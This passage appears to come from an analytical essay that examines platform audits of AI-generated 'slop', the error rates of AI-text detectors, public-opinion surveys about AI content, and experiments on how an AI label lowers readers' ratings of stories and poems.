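In May 2026, Kapwing repeated the exercise on TikTok and judged 294 of the first 500 videos, or 59%, to be AI slop. (One heading in Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* gives the share as "one in three", which contradicts the report's own count.) Kapwing also checked 10,742 videos on the pages for popular hashtags. The share it judged to be slop varied so widely by category that an average for all of TikTok would not describe every user's feed. It was 57.4% for children's videos, 35% for science and education, 1.6% for fitness and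 1.3% for fashion. Under #cartoonkids, people had made only 3 of the 100 videos checked.

The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* points out that Kapwing has a commercial interest in human-made video and that its reviewers' judgements were subjective. The two audits also can't show a trend, because they covered different platforms seven months apart.

In February 2026, *The New York Times* reviewed more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children (Lajka, *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*). Over several weeks, its reporters used a private browser to play videos from popular children's channels such as CoComelon and Ms. Rachel, then scrolled through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. To identify AI-generated videos, they looked for YouTube's labels and visual errors such as extra limbs, and also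 used an AI detector.

The figure that people quote from this study, more than 40% with AI visuals, comes from a single 15-minute session after CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus", not from all 1,000 videos. Fifteen minutes fits only about 30 half-minute clips, or more if the viewer skips some. The session shows that a toddler can get from a popular nursery rhyme to a feed with a great deal of AI in it, but not how often that happens.

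*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined AI content in TikTok and Instagram search results. The researchers, from AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms' algorithms, chose search results over feeds because a feed shows more AI content to people who engage with it and less to people who avoid it. In June 2025 they searched for 13 hashtags, including #trump, #health, #history and translations, from new accounts that appeared to be in Spain, Germany and Poland. Two people independently judged from the images alone, without captions or AI labels, whether each of the top 30 results was AI-generated. They disagreed on about 10% of a trial sample and about 4% of the rest, and discussed each disagreement.

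On TikTok, 183 of 720 results contained AI imagery on 16 June and 161 of 690 did ten days later, about a quarter each time. Roughly a third of the 183 mixed AI images with ordinary footage, so "a quarter of videos are AI-generated" slightly overstates the finding. Stanusch and colleagues put the share on Instagram much lower, at about 4.9%, but their country totals add up to 19 posts out of 690, which is less than 3%. People often repeat the 25% figure as if it covered both platforms, and *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of AI labels, does the same.

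The choice of hashtags probably raised the count. None referred to AI, but the team chose some because AI images on the subject had already gone viral, such as a fake photograph of the Pope in a Balenciaga coat. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* nevertheless found a similar gap between platforms in posts containing misinformation. AI images or video appeared in 24% of such posts on TikTok, 19% on YouTube and 2.6% on Instagram. These percentages cover only misleading posts, so they don't measure AI's share of a feed, but they suggest that Instagram did have less AI content than TikTok.

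### How AI detectors estimate a share

Some AI-generated videos can be recognized by visible errors such as extra limbs, but a LinkedIn post has no such errors. Researchers therefore have to rely on AI detectors to count AI-written text.

A text detector is a model that developers train on many texts whose origin they know. It learns which patterns are typical of machine writing. Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, describes these patterns as words, phrases and linguistic quirks. The detector estimates how closely a new text resembles the machine-written ones. Because it relies on resemblance and not on a mark left by a chatbot, it can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a human text that it labels as AI, and a miss is an AI text that it labels as human.

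EditLens, a free model that the detection company Pangram developed with other researchers, estimates the probability that a text belongs to each of four classes, from human-written (class 0) to AI-generated (class 3), with degrees of AI editing in between. Multiplying each class number by its probability, adding the results and dividing by 3, the highest class number, gives a score from 0 to 1. For example, a post with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% for classes 0 to 3 scores (0.2 + 0.6 + 1.2) / 3 = 0.67.

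Researchers leave out short texts, which contain too few patterns to judge whether AI wrote them. Wu, Ng and colleagues collected 1.4 million LinkedIn posts for *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (2026) and dropped the 29% with fewer than 50 words. People seem to use AI more for longer posts, so an estimate that covers only posts of 50 words or more is probably too high for LinkedIn as a whole.

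Detectors also need examples from the generators they are meant to recognise. Deezer's tool recognises music from generators such as Suno and Udio, but the company needs data from a new generator to add it reliably. Deezer says the tool is getting better at recognising unfamiliar generators. Even so, its figures for AI-generated uploads could be too low if people switch to generators the tool hasn't learned to recognise.

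Pew Research Center (2026) accepts that detectors misjudge individual documents, and so draws its conclusions from very large collections. A large collection removes much of the random error from an estimate, but it doesn't remove false positives. A detector that wrongly flags one human text in a hundred will flag about 10,000 in a million human texts. Researchers can correct for this by measuring what share of texts the detector flags from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, almost none of which can be AI-written.

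Pew Research Center used the EditLens model to test about 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for signs of AI authorship. The model flagged 1.09% of .com pages in early 2021 and 9.35% in the first half of 2026, according to Pew's *Signs of AI authorship are less common in .edu and .gov domains*. False positives could account for about one percentage point of the 2026 figure, so most of the rise is real.

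Fortune (2026) reported that 10% of a random sample of 10,000 web pages from July 2026 showed significant signs of AI authorship. Slashdot's *One-Third of Web Pages are Now Written With AI, Says Pew Research* refers to the 35% that Pew found among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Many pages show no date, and Pew Research Center warns that the dated ones don't represent the whole web. Neither number measures exposure, because each page counts once however many people visit it.

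### Correcting the LinkedIn figures

Wu and colleagues ran the AI-text detector EditLens on 995,629 LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026, and it classified 23.16% of them as "AI-generated". It also put 6.56% of 109,355 posts from October 2012 to March 2022 in that class. Those posts predate ChatGPT, so the 6.56% is an estimate of the false positive rate. The study also found that AI-written posts attract slightly more engagement.

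Simply subtracting 6.56 from 23.16 would remove too much, because only human posts can be false positives. If p is the true share of AI posts, d the proportion of AI posts that the detector catches and f the false positive rate, then

flagged share = p × d + (1 − p) × f

and therefore

p = (flagged share − f) / (d − f).

If EditLens misses no AI posts, d is 1 and p, the share of posts that are AI-generated, is (23.16 − 6.56) / (100 − 6.56), or about 17.8%. Out of 10,000 recent posts, it would flag all 1,777 AI posts and 539 of the 8,223 human ones, so nearly a quarter of the flagged posts would be human-written.

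But the model probably misses some AI posts, which would make 17.8% too low. If it caught only 78% of them, the missed posts and false positives would cancel out, and the original 23% would be right. The correction also assumes that people now write much as they did before 2022. If LinkedIn users have picked up phrases from chatbots, the false positive rate has risen, and the true share is lower. The older posts also came from a different data provider, so they may not be comparable to the recent ones.

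The classes in the middle are much less reliable. EditLens flagged some use of AI in 84.7% of the recent posts, but also in 58.1% of posts written before ChatGPT. An estimate that AI had a hand in 85% of LinkedIn posts would therefore include many false positives.

EditLens flagged 6.56% of old LinkedIn posts but 1.09% of old .com pages. Pew may have set its threshold differently, but the kind of text probably matters too, since LinkedIn posts are short and rather formulaic. A false positive rate measured on one kind of writing therefore may not apply to another.

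The best-known LinkedIn figure, about 41%, comes from Pangram's commercial detector. Pangram offers an extension for the Chrome browser that checks posts as people scroll past them, and it asked users to share the results. It gathered roughly a million posts that its users had encountered between April and June 2026, so this is a measure of exposure, as 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* stresses. The Decoder reproduced the results for fully AI-generated posts:

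| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Posts of over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

The 41% is the highest figure in the table. The share across everything the extension scanned was 13.8%, according to Pangram's report, as quoted in *As social networks fill up with AI slop*.

Pangram says its detector wrongly flags about one in 10,000 human-written texts. Even if its false positive rate on long posts were as high as EditLens's 6.56%, the formula would still give about 37% for long LinkedIn posts. False positives are therefore a smaller concern than the choice of readers, all of whom had installed an AI detector and agreed to share data. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told 404 Media that the result is probably a lower bound, because such people are more likely to block or mute those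 who post AI content. That is plausible, but people may also install the extension because their feeds are already full of suspicious posts. Pangram also has a commercial interest in a high figure because it sells AI detection.

Most of the gap between 41% and 17.8% comes from counting different things. Wu and colleagues sampled posts of 50 words or more, regardless of how many people saw them, and their data end before Pangram's begin. According to PPC Land, Originality.ai, a rival detection company, classified an even higher share as likely AI, 53.7% of 3,368 long posts from 2025. Those posts all came from 99 influential profiles, whose owners may post far more, and use more AI, than an ordinary member.

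False positives most distort figures for people who have "at least one" AI item. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one human-made song in a thousand, and a listener has 500 human-made songs. The chance that it flags at least one of them is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000, the chance is about 5%. The accuracy of Deezer's 57% therefore depends heavily on its detector's exact error rate, whereas an error rate of one in a thousand would hardly affect its count of daily AI uploads.

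### What a share can't show

A new account's feed reflects what a platform recommends before it has data on the user. TikTok starts newcomers on broadly popular videos, then adjusts to what they follow, like and watch. After a few months, someone who swipes past AI videos may see a far smaller share than Kapwing's 59%, while someone who watches them, even to mock them, may see more, as DiResta and Goldstein did after a few clicks. People who watch slop to mock it are probably also the most likely to complain about it in public. To study established accounts, researchers at Rutgers University have built the *Social AI Feed Detector*, a browser extension that measures how much AI-generated content appears in consenting users' X and LinkedIn feeds and how they engage with it.

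The audits also can't distinguish low-quality content from AI-generated content. Kapwing defines slop as careless and low-quality, but its TikTok reviewers counted any video with obvious AI visuals, along with poor compilations that had AI scripts and voices. That rule would include a carefully made AI animation and might miss a careless video whose images looked real. Stanusch and colleagues didn't judge quality. Their AI results included political satire showing leaders as toddlers and animations of processes inside the body, some of which viewers may have enjoyed or found useful.

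The share of AI-generated content also doesn't measure how annoyed people are. Kapwing found slop in 57.4% of children's videos on TikTok and 1.3% of fashion videos, so parents browsing children's videos and people browsing fashion would be natural groups for the log cabin test. But Kapwing counted videos and didn't ask viewers how they felt. The audits show only that some audiences see enough AI-generated content for the volume explanation to be possible, but on Deezer hardly anyone hears enough of it for volume to be the main complaint.

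## What opinion surveys find, and what their questions measure

Finding out whether viewers mind AI-generated videos requires asking them, since an audit of a feed can only count the videos. Pollsters have asked the public about AI many times since 2021, and the answers seem to conflict. About one in six Americans expects AI to be good for society, yet in 2023 three in five British and American consumers apparently preferred social media posts made with it.

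Sorting the surveys by subject resolves much of the conflict between them. Many ask about AI in general, which covers chatbots, job losses and medical research as well as AI-generated images like Shrimp Jesus. Others ask about one kind of AI-generated content, such as songs or news articles. A few ask about the state of the media people use, for example how often they come across AI slop or whether content has become worse, and only these bear directly on the volume explanation.

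### How pollsters find respondents

Pew Research Center finds its respondents by post. It draws home addresses at random and invites people to join a panel that answers surveys regularly, which gives nearly all American adults a chance of selection, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Because chance decides whom Pew invites, statisticians can work out how far a result is likely to be from the true figure. If a share p of n respondents gives an answer, the margin of error is

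1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

and in about 95 of 100 such surveys the true figure would lie within that distance of the result. For a result of 50%, the margin is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 respondents and 5.6 points with 307. Pollsters often publish a slightly larger margin to allow for weighting, which means counting some people's answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population in age, education and other traits.

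People selected at random for a survey may not answer. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% of the Pew panel members contacted for its February 2026 survey replied. But only 12% of the people Pew had originally tried to recruit had responded, 74% of those had agreed to join the panel, and 40% of those who agreed were still active. Multiplying the four percentages gives an overall response rate of about 3%. Weighting corrects for many differences between the respondents and everyone else, including how often they use the internet, but it can't correct for differences that nobody measured.

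Many commercial surveys instead use opt-in panels of people who have signed up to answer questions online, often for small payments. The pollster picks a mix of ages and sexes that resembles the population. Because panel members aren't chosen at random, the margin-of-error formula has no firm basis, even if the company prints a margin of error. People who volunteer for online surveys may also spend more time online than their neighbours, which is a particular problem when the question is how much AI they see there. A larger sample doesn't remove this bias.

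Several of the most quoted surveys come from companies that advise marketers or sell them tools. These companies choose the questions, the definitions and the number in the headline, so they can get a useful result without altering any answers.

### Opinions about AI in general

Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 American adults whether they thought the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on society would be positive or negative over the next 20 years. 16% expected a positive impact, 40% expected a negative one, 31% expected equal amounts of both, and 13% weren't sure. The margin of error was 1.6 points.

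Few of these people seem to have had AI-generated content in mind. Asked in the same survey for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, and 2% social media. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 1,515 people who rated AI's risks to society as high for their main reason. The most common worry was that AI makes people dependent, lazy or less thoughtful (22%). Another 11% mentioned the difficulty of telling what is real, 9% job losses, and 4% harm to education or to art and artists. None of the categories Pew sorted the answers into concerned the amount of AI-generated content.

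The survey trends don't match the history of AI slop well. Since 2021 Pew has asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in summer 2023, 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) correctly reports that concern has grown since 2021. But the whole increase came in the months after ChatGPT's release, well before Shrimp Jesus, and concern didn't rise while "slop" was becoming a word of the year.

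According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The increase in the last year was largest among adults under 30, whose share went from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The share of these younger adults who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs also rose, from 62% to 75%, and the share who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%. Either change could have turned them against AI even if they had seen no bad AI-generated images.

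YouGov polls found that the share of respondents with negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*. Axios attributes the hostility to fears about jobs, electricity prices, wealth and the environment, and does not mention slop.

The University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC* found the opposite trend, with positive views of AI's effect on society growing to a majority of American adults by December 2025. Two months later, Pew found that 16% were positive. Part of the gap comes from Pew's answer options, since 44% of its respondents chose "equally positive and negative" or "not sure". But even among the rest, only 29% were positive. South Carolina's sample probably also contained more AI users. In its survey, 52% had used AI assistants for work or study, while 49% of Pew's respondents used chatbots for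 any purpose, though Pew's broader question should have produced the higher figure.

### Learning that AI made something you liked

In its 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, Pew asked how important it was to them to be able to tell whether pictures, video and text "were made by artificial intelligence (AI) or made by people". For 76% it was extremely important (46%) or very important (30%). Only 3% were extremely confident that they could tell, and 9% were very confident.

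Search Engine Journal, a trade site for people who work on search rankings, reported that 76% wanted AI content labelled, but Pew's question hadn't mentioned labels. Most people who want to be able to tell would probably welcome a label, but some might prefer to learn the signs of AI or use software that spots them. The 76% figure also doesn't show why people want to know. They may dislike AI, fear deception or want to skip such content faster, as in the worked example of the 100-item feed.

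Pew's 12% excludes the 35% of respondents who were "somewhat confident". Including them brings the share who were at least somewhat confident to 47%. Billion Dollar Boy's *The Real Impact of AI on the Creator Economy* (2025) reports that 45% of consumers surveyed in Britain and the United States felt confident that they could identify AI-generated posts by online creators. Comparing only the headline figures, 12% and 45%, could suggest that these consumers were almost four times as likely to be confident as Pew's respondents.

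Pew's most useful questions on this subject ask people to imagine learning that AI made something they already like. One began "Imagine you see a painting you really like" and asked whether later finding out that AI made it would make them like it more, like it less, or not change their views. Similar questions covered a song, a news article they learned a lot from, a candidate's speech and a helpful customer service chat.

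| What AI turns out to have made or done | Worse opinion | No change | Better opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign speech | 71% | 25% | 3% |
| A news article | 56% | 36% | 7% |
| A painting | 49% | 48% | 3% |
| A customer service chat | 41% | 53% | 6% |
| A song | 38% | 58% | 3% |

Pew put each question to a random half of its panel, about 2,500 people, so the margin of error is roughly 2.3 points and the 11-point gap between paintings and songs is unlikely to be chance. The painting question is about a single work that the respondent already considers good, so neither quality nor volume can explain why 49% would like it less. The origin explanation seems to be right about paintings for about half the public but not for the other half.

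The news article and the speech are less clear cases. A reader who knows that chatbots make mistakes has good reason to feel less confident about what an AI-written article taught them, and a candidate's speech is supposed to express the candidate's own views. In every case the respondent learns of the AI's role "later", which may suggest that somebody hid it. Some people who said they would like the painting less might have accepted one with a notice beside it. The respondents were also predicting their own reactions, which people often do badly.

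Survey results on AI in advertising differ depending on whether respondents are stating a preference or saying they are less likely to buy. In October 2025 the business advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,539 American consumers, and half preferred to buy from "brands that do not use GenAI", meaning generative AI in advertising, messages and other content for customers. In a July 2025 CivicScience survey, reported in EMARKETER's *Consumers are rejecting AI-generated creator content*, 31% said AI in ads made them less likely to pick a brand. Respondents can prefer AI-free brands without giving anything up if price and quality are equal. Becoming less likely to buy is a stronger commitment, which may be why fewer people made it.

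Attitudes also depend on what AI is used for. EMARKETER cites an August 2025 Goldman Sachs survey in which 54% of Generation Z (people born from about 1997) preferred no AI involvement in creative work, while only 13% wanted none in shopping. Many young people seem to want certain kinds of work to stay human, which is different from disliking AI in general.

In an earlier edition of the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report, 52% of Americans and 63% of Britons said they would be uncomfortable with news produced mostly by AI, though people were more comfortable with its use for transcription and translation, according to the broadcasting trade site IBC. For the 2026 edition (Reuters Institute, 2026), YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, about 2,000 in each. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10%, and 44% of active users trusted AI-generated news, according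 to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Because the 44% covers only people who had already chosen to use chatbots, it doesn't show that the public has grown more comfortable since the earlier edition.

### What people notice in their feeds

*Eight-in-ten Americans see AI on social media at least sometimes* (2026) reports a poll of 1,000 American adults that the polling company Verasight conducted on 11 May 2026. The full question was "How often do you see AI on social media?" Of those polled, 20% said always, 36% often and 25% sometimes. The combined share is 80% rather than 81% because of rounding. Verasight recruits its panel partly by random sampling of addresses and phone numbers and partly through online advertising, and it reports a margin of error of 3.3 points.

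When a survey asks how often people see "AI", the term could mean a fake photograph, a chatbot's reply under a post, an advertisement for an AI program, an argument about AI, or a human-made picture that the viewer wrongly suspected was AI-generated. The answers also don't show whether people like what they see, since someone who enjoys AI-generated cat videos every evening and someone who can't stand them would both answer "often".

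In February 2026 the market research company Glimpse asked 2,250 social media users in the United States, Britain and Australia about "AI slop". Sprout Social's *Q1 2026 Pulse Survey Analysis* (2026) describes slop as "mass-produced, often low-quality or pointless content" generated at scale for views and engagement. Of those surveyed, 26% said they saw slop very often, 30% often and 26% sometimes. Sprout Social sells software for managing social media accounts, so it gains when companies worry about how their posts look.

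In Sprout Social's survey, 56% said they saw "AI slop" often or very often, and in Verasight's, 56% said they saw "AI" often or always. One might expect a smaller figure for slop, since it is supposed to be only a part of AI-generated content. Perhaps many people now use the two terms for the same thing, as some of the linguists' examples suggested. The match could also be a coincidence, because one sample was American and included a few people who don't use social media, while the other came from three countries and included only users. To find out, a pollster would have to give the two wordings to random halves of one sample.

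Seeing slop is different from being bothered by it. Sprout Social reported that 83% see slop at least sometimes. It also asked whether people had "unfollowed, muted or blocked a brand or creator" because the content "felt like AI slop (i.e., low-effort or repetitive)". Combining the answers of its four age groups, about 40% said they had. Even that figure may overstate the objection to AI, since people also block human creators whose posts are repetitive.

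The same survey gives conflicting evidence about which generation dislikes slop most. Baby boomers, now in their sixties and seventies, saw the least slop, with 37% meeting it regularly, but 56% of them would be very unlikely to interact with it. Among Generation Z, 40% would be unlikely to interact and 34% at least somewhat likely. By this measure, the people who see the least slop dislike it most, which is the opposite of what the volume explanation predicts. But half of Generation Z had unfollowed, muted or blocked an account over slop, compared with 29% of boomers. Younger people may have done so more often because they had met more slop. Boomers may also be unlikely to interact with most content, since 33% of them would immediately skip any video longer than a minute, compared with 13% of Generation Z.

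Sprout Social also asked respondents to choose the one thing they most wanted brands to stop doing on social media. Posting AI-generated content without labels came first, with 28%, ahead of tricks to attract engagement (23%). Only 12% chose posting too frequently. The last figure suggests that quantity is not the main complaint, but that option covers only how often one brand posts, and a feed can fill up even if every brand posts modestly.

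Gartner (2026) asked about the media environment as a whole. In results published in June 2026, 49% of respondents agreed that generative AI "has made the quality of content available worse", as did 57% of Generation Z and millennials (born between about 1981 and 1996). Only 307 people took part, so even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of about 5.6 points, and the true overall figure could be anywhere from 43% to 55%. If half of them were in the younger group, the margin on the 57% would be about 8 points.

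Gartner analyst Kate Muhl concluded that AI is increasing the volume of media but not necessarily its value. Agreement with the survey's statement about quality doesn't show whether people thought the added volume had made good work harder to find or were thinking of individual pieces that were badly made.

People also tend to agree with survey statements, particularly if they have no firm opinion. In the Sprout Social survey, 88% at least somewhat agreed that "the rise of video generation AI tools" had left them with "less trust in the news I see on social media". But only 35% of the same people reported a fall when asked neutrally whether their trust in social media had risen, fallen or stayed the same over the past year. The two questions also differ in subject, but the wording probably explains part of the 53-point gap.

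### Where the fall from 60% to 26% comes from

EMARKETER, a market research company, reported that consumer enthusiasm for creators' AI-generated work fell from 60% in 2023 to 26% in 2025, as feeds filled with slop. These figures are among the most often quoted as evidence of a backlash. They come from *Global Ad Spend Surges on AI Creator Content Despite Growing Consumer Resistance* (2025), a press release by Billion Dollar Boy, an agency that runs influencer advertising campaigns.

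The polling company Censuswide surveyed 4,000 people aged 16 and over in Britain and the United States in November 2023, and another 4,000 in June and July 2025. Both surveys measured the share of people who preferred "generative AI creator content" to "traditional creator content". People can prefer AI-made posts without being enthusiastic about them, and those who stop preferring them may no longer have a preference.

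The two labels may also have changed in meaning. The glossary in Billion Dollar Boy's *AI as a Creative Muse* (2024), the full report on the first survey, counts TikTok filters as generative AI. By that definition, a 2023 respondent who liked face filters would count as preferring generative AI. In 2025 the agency described traditional content as "content produced exclusively by humans", which brings to mind a contest between people and machines. If respondents read these descriptions, those in 2023 and 2025 were answering rather different questions.

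The 60% is the stranger of the two figures, and the preference it records looks more like a guess about something new than a settled taste. In the 2023 survey, 61% were unsure whether they had ever engaged with AI-generated creator content. Since 60 and 61 add up to 121, at least 21% of respondents preferred content they weren't sure they had ever seen. Other answers were much less favourable. Only 35% thought AI would improve the quality of creators' work, and 34% thought it would change the industry for the better. British consumers were less optimistic than Americans about AI's effect on the industry (28% against 39%), but more of them preferred AI content (66% against 57%).

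By 2025 the more specific opinions had mostly held steady or improved. The agency compared what people had predicted in 2023 with what they thought had happened:

| Opinion of AI's effect on creators' work | Predicted in 2023 | Observed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Improves quality | 35% | 38% |
| Improves diversity | 35% | 41% |
| Positive disruption | 34% | 31% |
| Negative disruption | 18% | 32% |

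Only the last line changed as we would expect if the backlash were growing. EMARKETER reported the change as an increase in the share who say AI is harming the industry, although the 18% had been predicting future harm.

Billion Dollar Boy connects the fall in preference with the spread of slop, but the published results include no question about why people had changed their minds. They do include one about volume. In 2025, 44% agreed that AI had increased the amount of content, and in 2023, 41% had expected it to increase the amount that creators produce. A change of three points can't account for a fall of 34. (The press release itself calls the fall a "44% drop", which is wrong either way, since 60 to 26 is a fall of 34 percentage points, or 57%.)

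Each survey's headline result suited what the agency was selling at the time. The agency published the 60% figure in November 2023, in its announcement of Muse, a new unit for making campaigns with generative AI and other new technology (Billion Dollar Boy, 2023). Two years later, many clients were already using AI, and Billion Dollar Boy advised them to work with experts who could help them avoid slop. Preference for AI-made posts probably did decline, because a drop of 34 points is too large for chance and the novelty had worn off. But two surveys with uncertain definitions can't show how far it declined or that slop was the reason.

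### Age groups and countries

Younger Americans use AI more than older ones but expect less good from it. In the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over. Yet 48% of the younger group expected AI to harm society, compared with 35% of the older group. Older people were also more often unsure (21% against 8%). Excluding those who were unsure, the shares expecting harm are 52% and 44%, so about five points of the 13-point gap reflect older people's uncertainty rather than greater optimism.

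Young people can be pessimistic about AI and still enjoy what it makes. In the 2025 Billion Dollar Boy survey, 40% of people aged 25 to 34 preferred AI-made creator content, compared with 26% of all consumers. Generation Z was also the group most open to interacting with slop in Sprout Social's survey. A young person can worry about losing a job to AI, laugh at an AI-made video and block an account that posts many of them, but only the blocking would be part of the backlash against AI-generated content.

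Americans are also more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed, according to Faverio and Kikuchi. Ipsos's 2026 AI Monitor found that people in Latin America and Asia were more likely than Europeans and North Americans to think AI products bring more benefits than drawbacks, according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*. The share who thought so was 71% in Peru, 66% in Mexico and 56% in both Brazil and Argentina. Axios cites Stanford data showing that the share of people worldwide who expect more good than harm from AI rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Global polls such as these mostly take place online, so in poorer countries they probably over-represent city dwellers and educated people.

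People who like AI products still want to know what AI made. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 79% of respondents in 30 countries agreed that companies should have to disclose their use of AI. Wanting disclosure therefore can't be simply a sign of hostility, which makes Pew's 76% weaker evidence for the origin explanation.

Which country dislikes AI-generated content more can also depend on the type of content. Britons were more uncomfortable than Americans about news made mostly by AI, but in the Billion Dollar Boy survey they were keener on AI-made creator content.

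### Questions that would separate volume from AI

Pollsters could do better with a split ballot, in which randomly chosen groups answer different versions of the same question. One version might read: "Imagine that 2 of every 40 posts in your feed are AI-generated pictures. They are as well made as the other posts, but you didn't ask for them. Would this bother you?" A second group would read about 20 of every 40 posts. Two more groups would read the same versions with pictures by people who are paid for each one they post. Suppose that these shares said yes (the numbers are invented):

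| Who made the pictures | 2 of 40 posts | 20 of 40 posts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 50% |
| AI | 30% | 70% |

The effect of origin is 20 points, the increase from replacing people with AI at either quantity. The effect of volume is 40 points, the increase from raising the quantity, whoever made the pictures. If the last figure were 90% instead of 70%, extra pictures would annoy people more when AI made them, so neither explanation would be enough on its own. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error is at most 4.4 points for the difference between two groups and 6.2 points for the comparison of two such differences. Adding versions with badly made pictures would measure the effect of quality but double the number of groups.

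The questionnaire should leave out the word "slop", or at least save it for the end, because the word implies that the content is bad. It should ask separately how often people see AI-generated posts and how much the posts bother them. It would also be useful to have respondents choose a single remedy: removing badly made AI posts, removing all AI posts, or limiting how many posts any account can publish in a day. People who object to poor quality should choose the first, those who object to AI itself the second, and those who object to the number of posts the third.

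People may be poor judges of how an imaginary feed would make them feel, and they often can't tell which posts in their real feed are AI-generated. A stronger survey would ask the same people the same questions every few months while a browser extension, like the one the Rutgers researchers built, estimated what share of their feed was AI-generated. If a person's irritation rose and fell with that share while their opinion of a single AI-made painting stayed the same, volume would be the more likely cause of the irritation.

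## Controlled experiments: the same content with and without an AI label

In Pew's survey, about half of Americans predicted they would like a painting less if they learned AI had made it. Experimenters can test such predictions by showing everyone the same piece, telling a random half that a person made it and the other half that AI did, and comparing the average ratings. The label penalty is how much lower the second group's average is. Both groups judge the same piece, so the quality explanation can't account for a difference between them. Neither can the volume explanation, since participants usually see only one piece or a handful.

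Some experiments also vary who really made the piece. Suppose readers rate two texts from 1 to 7, one by a person and one by a chatbot, with these average results (the numbers are invented):

| Real author | Readers told a person wrote it | Readers told AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot | 5.2 | 4.9 |

The AI label lowers the rating of either text by 0.3 points, and the chatbot's text rates 0.2 points higher than the person's, whichever author readers believe wrote it. When readers know the truth about both texts, the person's gets 5.0 and the chatbot's gets 4.9, so they seem to like the person's slightly more. Their objection to the chatbot as an author outweighs their small preference for its writing. Chatbot text presented as a person's work gets 5.2, the highest score in the table.

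### Sixteen experiments with stories and poems

Between March 2023 and June 2024, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants, reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026). They preregistered every experiment, recording their analysis plan before collecting the data. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people small amounts to take part in studies, and excluded anyone who failed an attention check.

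In the first experiment, 1,342 people each read one of six ChatGPT poems about impermanence, regret or memory. Some were told that ChatGPT had written it, while others were led to believe that "a poet" had. Everyone rated the poem's quality and creativity and how much they enjoyed it. In the later experiments the supposed human author was "a participant in a prior study", so the comparison was between AI and an anonymous amateur.

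Across all the experiments, the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an announcement from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. A story that would average 5.0 when credited to a human would average about 4.7 when labeled as AI-generated. The researchers found the drop consistently across different kinds of writing and ways of rating it.

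The penalty is consistent but small. In the first experiment, the label explained less than 1% of the variation in creativity ratings. Readers may also have reacted differently to the label. If half of them ignored it, as Pew's figures suggest, the others must have marked the writing down by about 12%. Raj and colleagues couldn't check this, because each person saw only one version.

They put most of their effort into finding something that would remove the penalty:

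| What the researchers changed | What happened to the penalty |
|---|---|
| First or third person, poem or prose, cheerful or sad | No consistent change |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller for aliens in one experiment, but not in the next |
| Asking readers to judge artistry or objective quality | No change |
| Giving readers an article about AI's impressive abilities first | No change |
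| Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture | Larger in one experiment, no change in two repeats |
| Telling readers that a person had written the piece using AI | About as large as for AI alone |

The repeats matter because 16 experiments with several measures each will produce some effects by chance. When a humanlike AI seemed to make readers harsher, Raj and colleagues ran the test twice more, with about 900 people each time. That effect disappeared, but the label penalty remained both times.

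To test whether readers were reacting to flaws in ChatGPT's writing that the label had made them look for, the last experiment used five stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022, almost certainly without AI. The 1,572 participants rated the stories 0.393 points lower when they thought AI had written them, and 0.390 points lower when they thought a person had used AI. The penalty appeared even though the label was false, which is strong evidence that readers were reacting to the stories' supposed origin.

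The only test of behaviour had a different result. It let 864 participants give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece of writing. The label had no detectable effect on how many did so, although an experiment of that size could easily miss a small effect.

The researchers hadn't expected the penalty to be so persistent. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), an early version of the work, reported no meaningful effect on short stories, only on emotional first-person poems. A year later, the team found a penalty for stories too. The researchers suggest that the novelty of ChatGPT may have worn off, or that the better model they used for the later stories made a difference. Their last data are from June 2024, the month *The New York Times* introduced its readers to the word "slop". The penalty therefore predates most of the public backlash, and these experiments can't show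 whether the backlash has since increased it or familiarity has reduced it.

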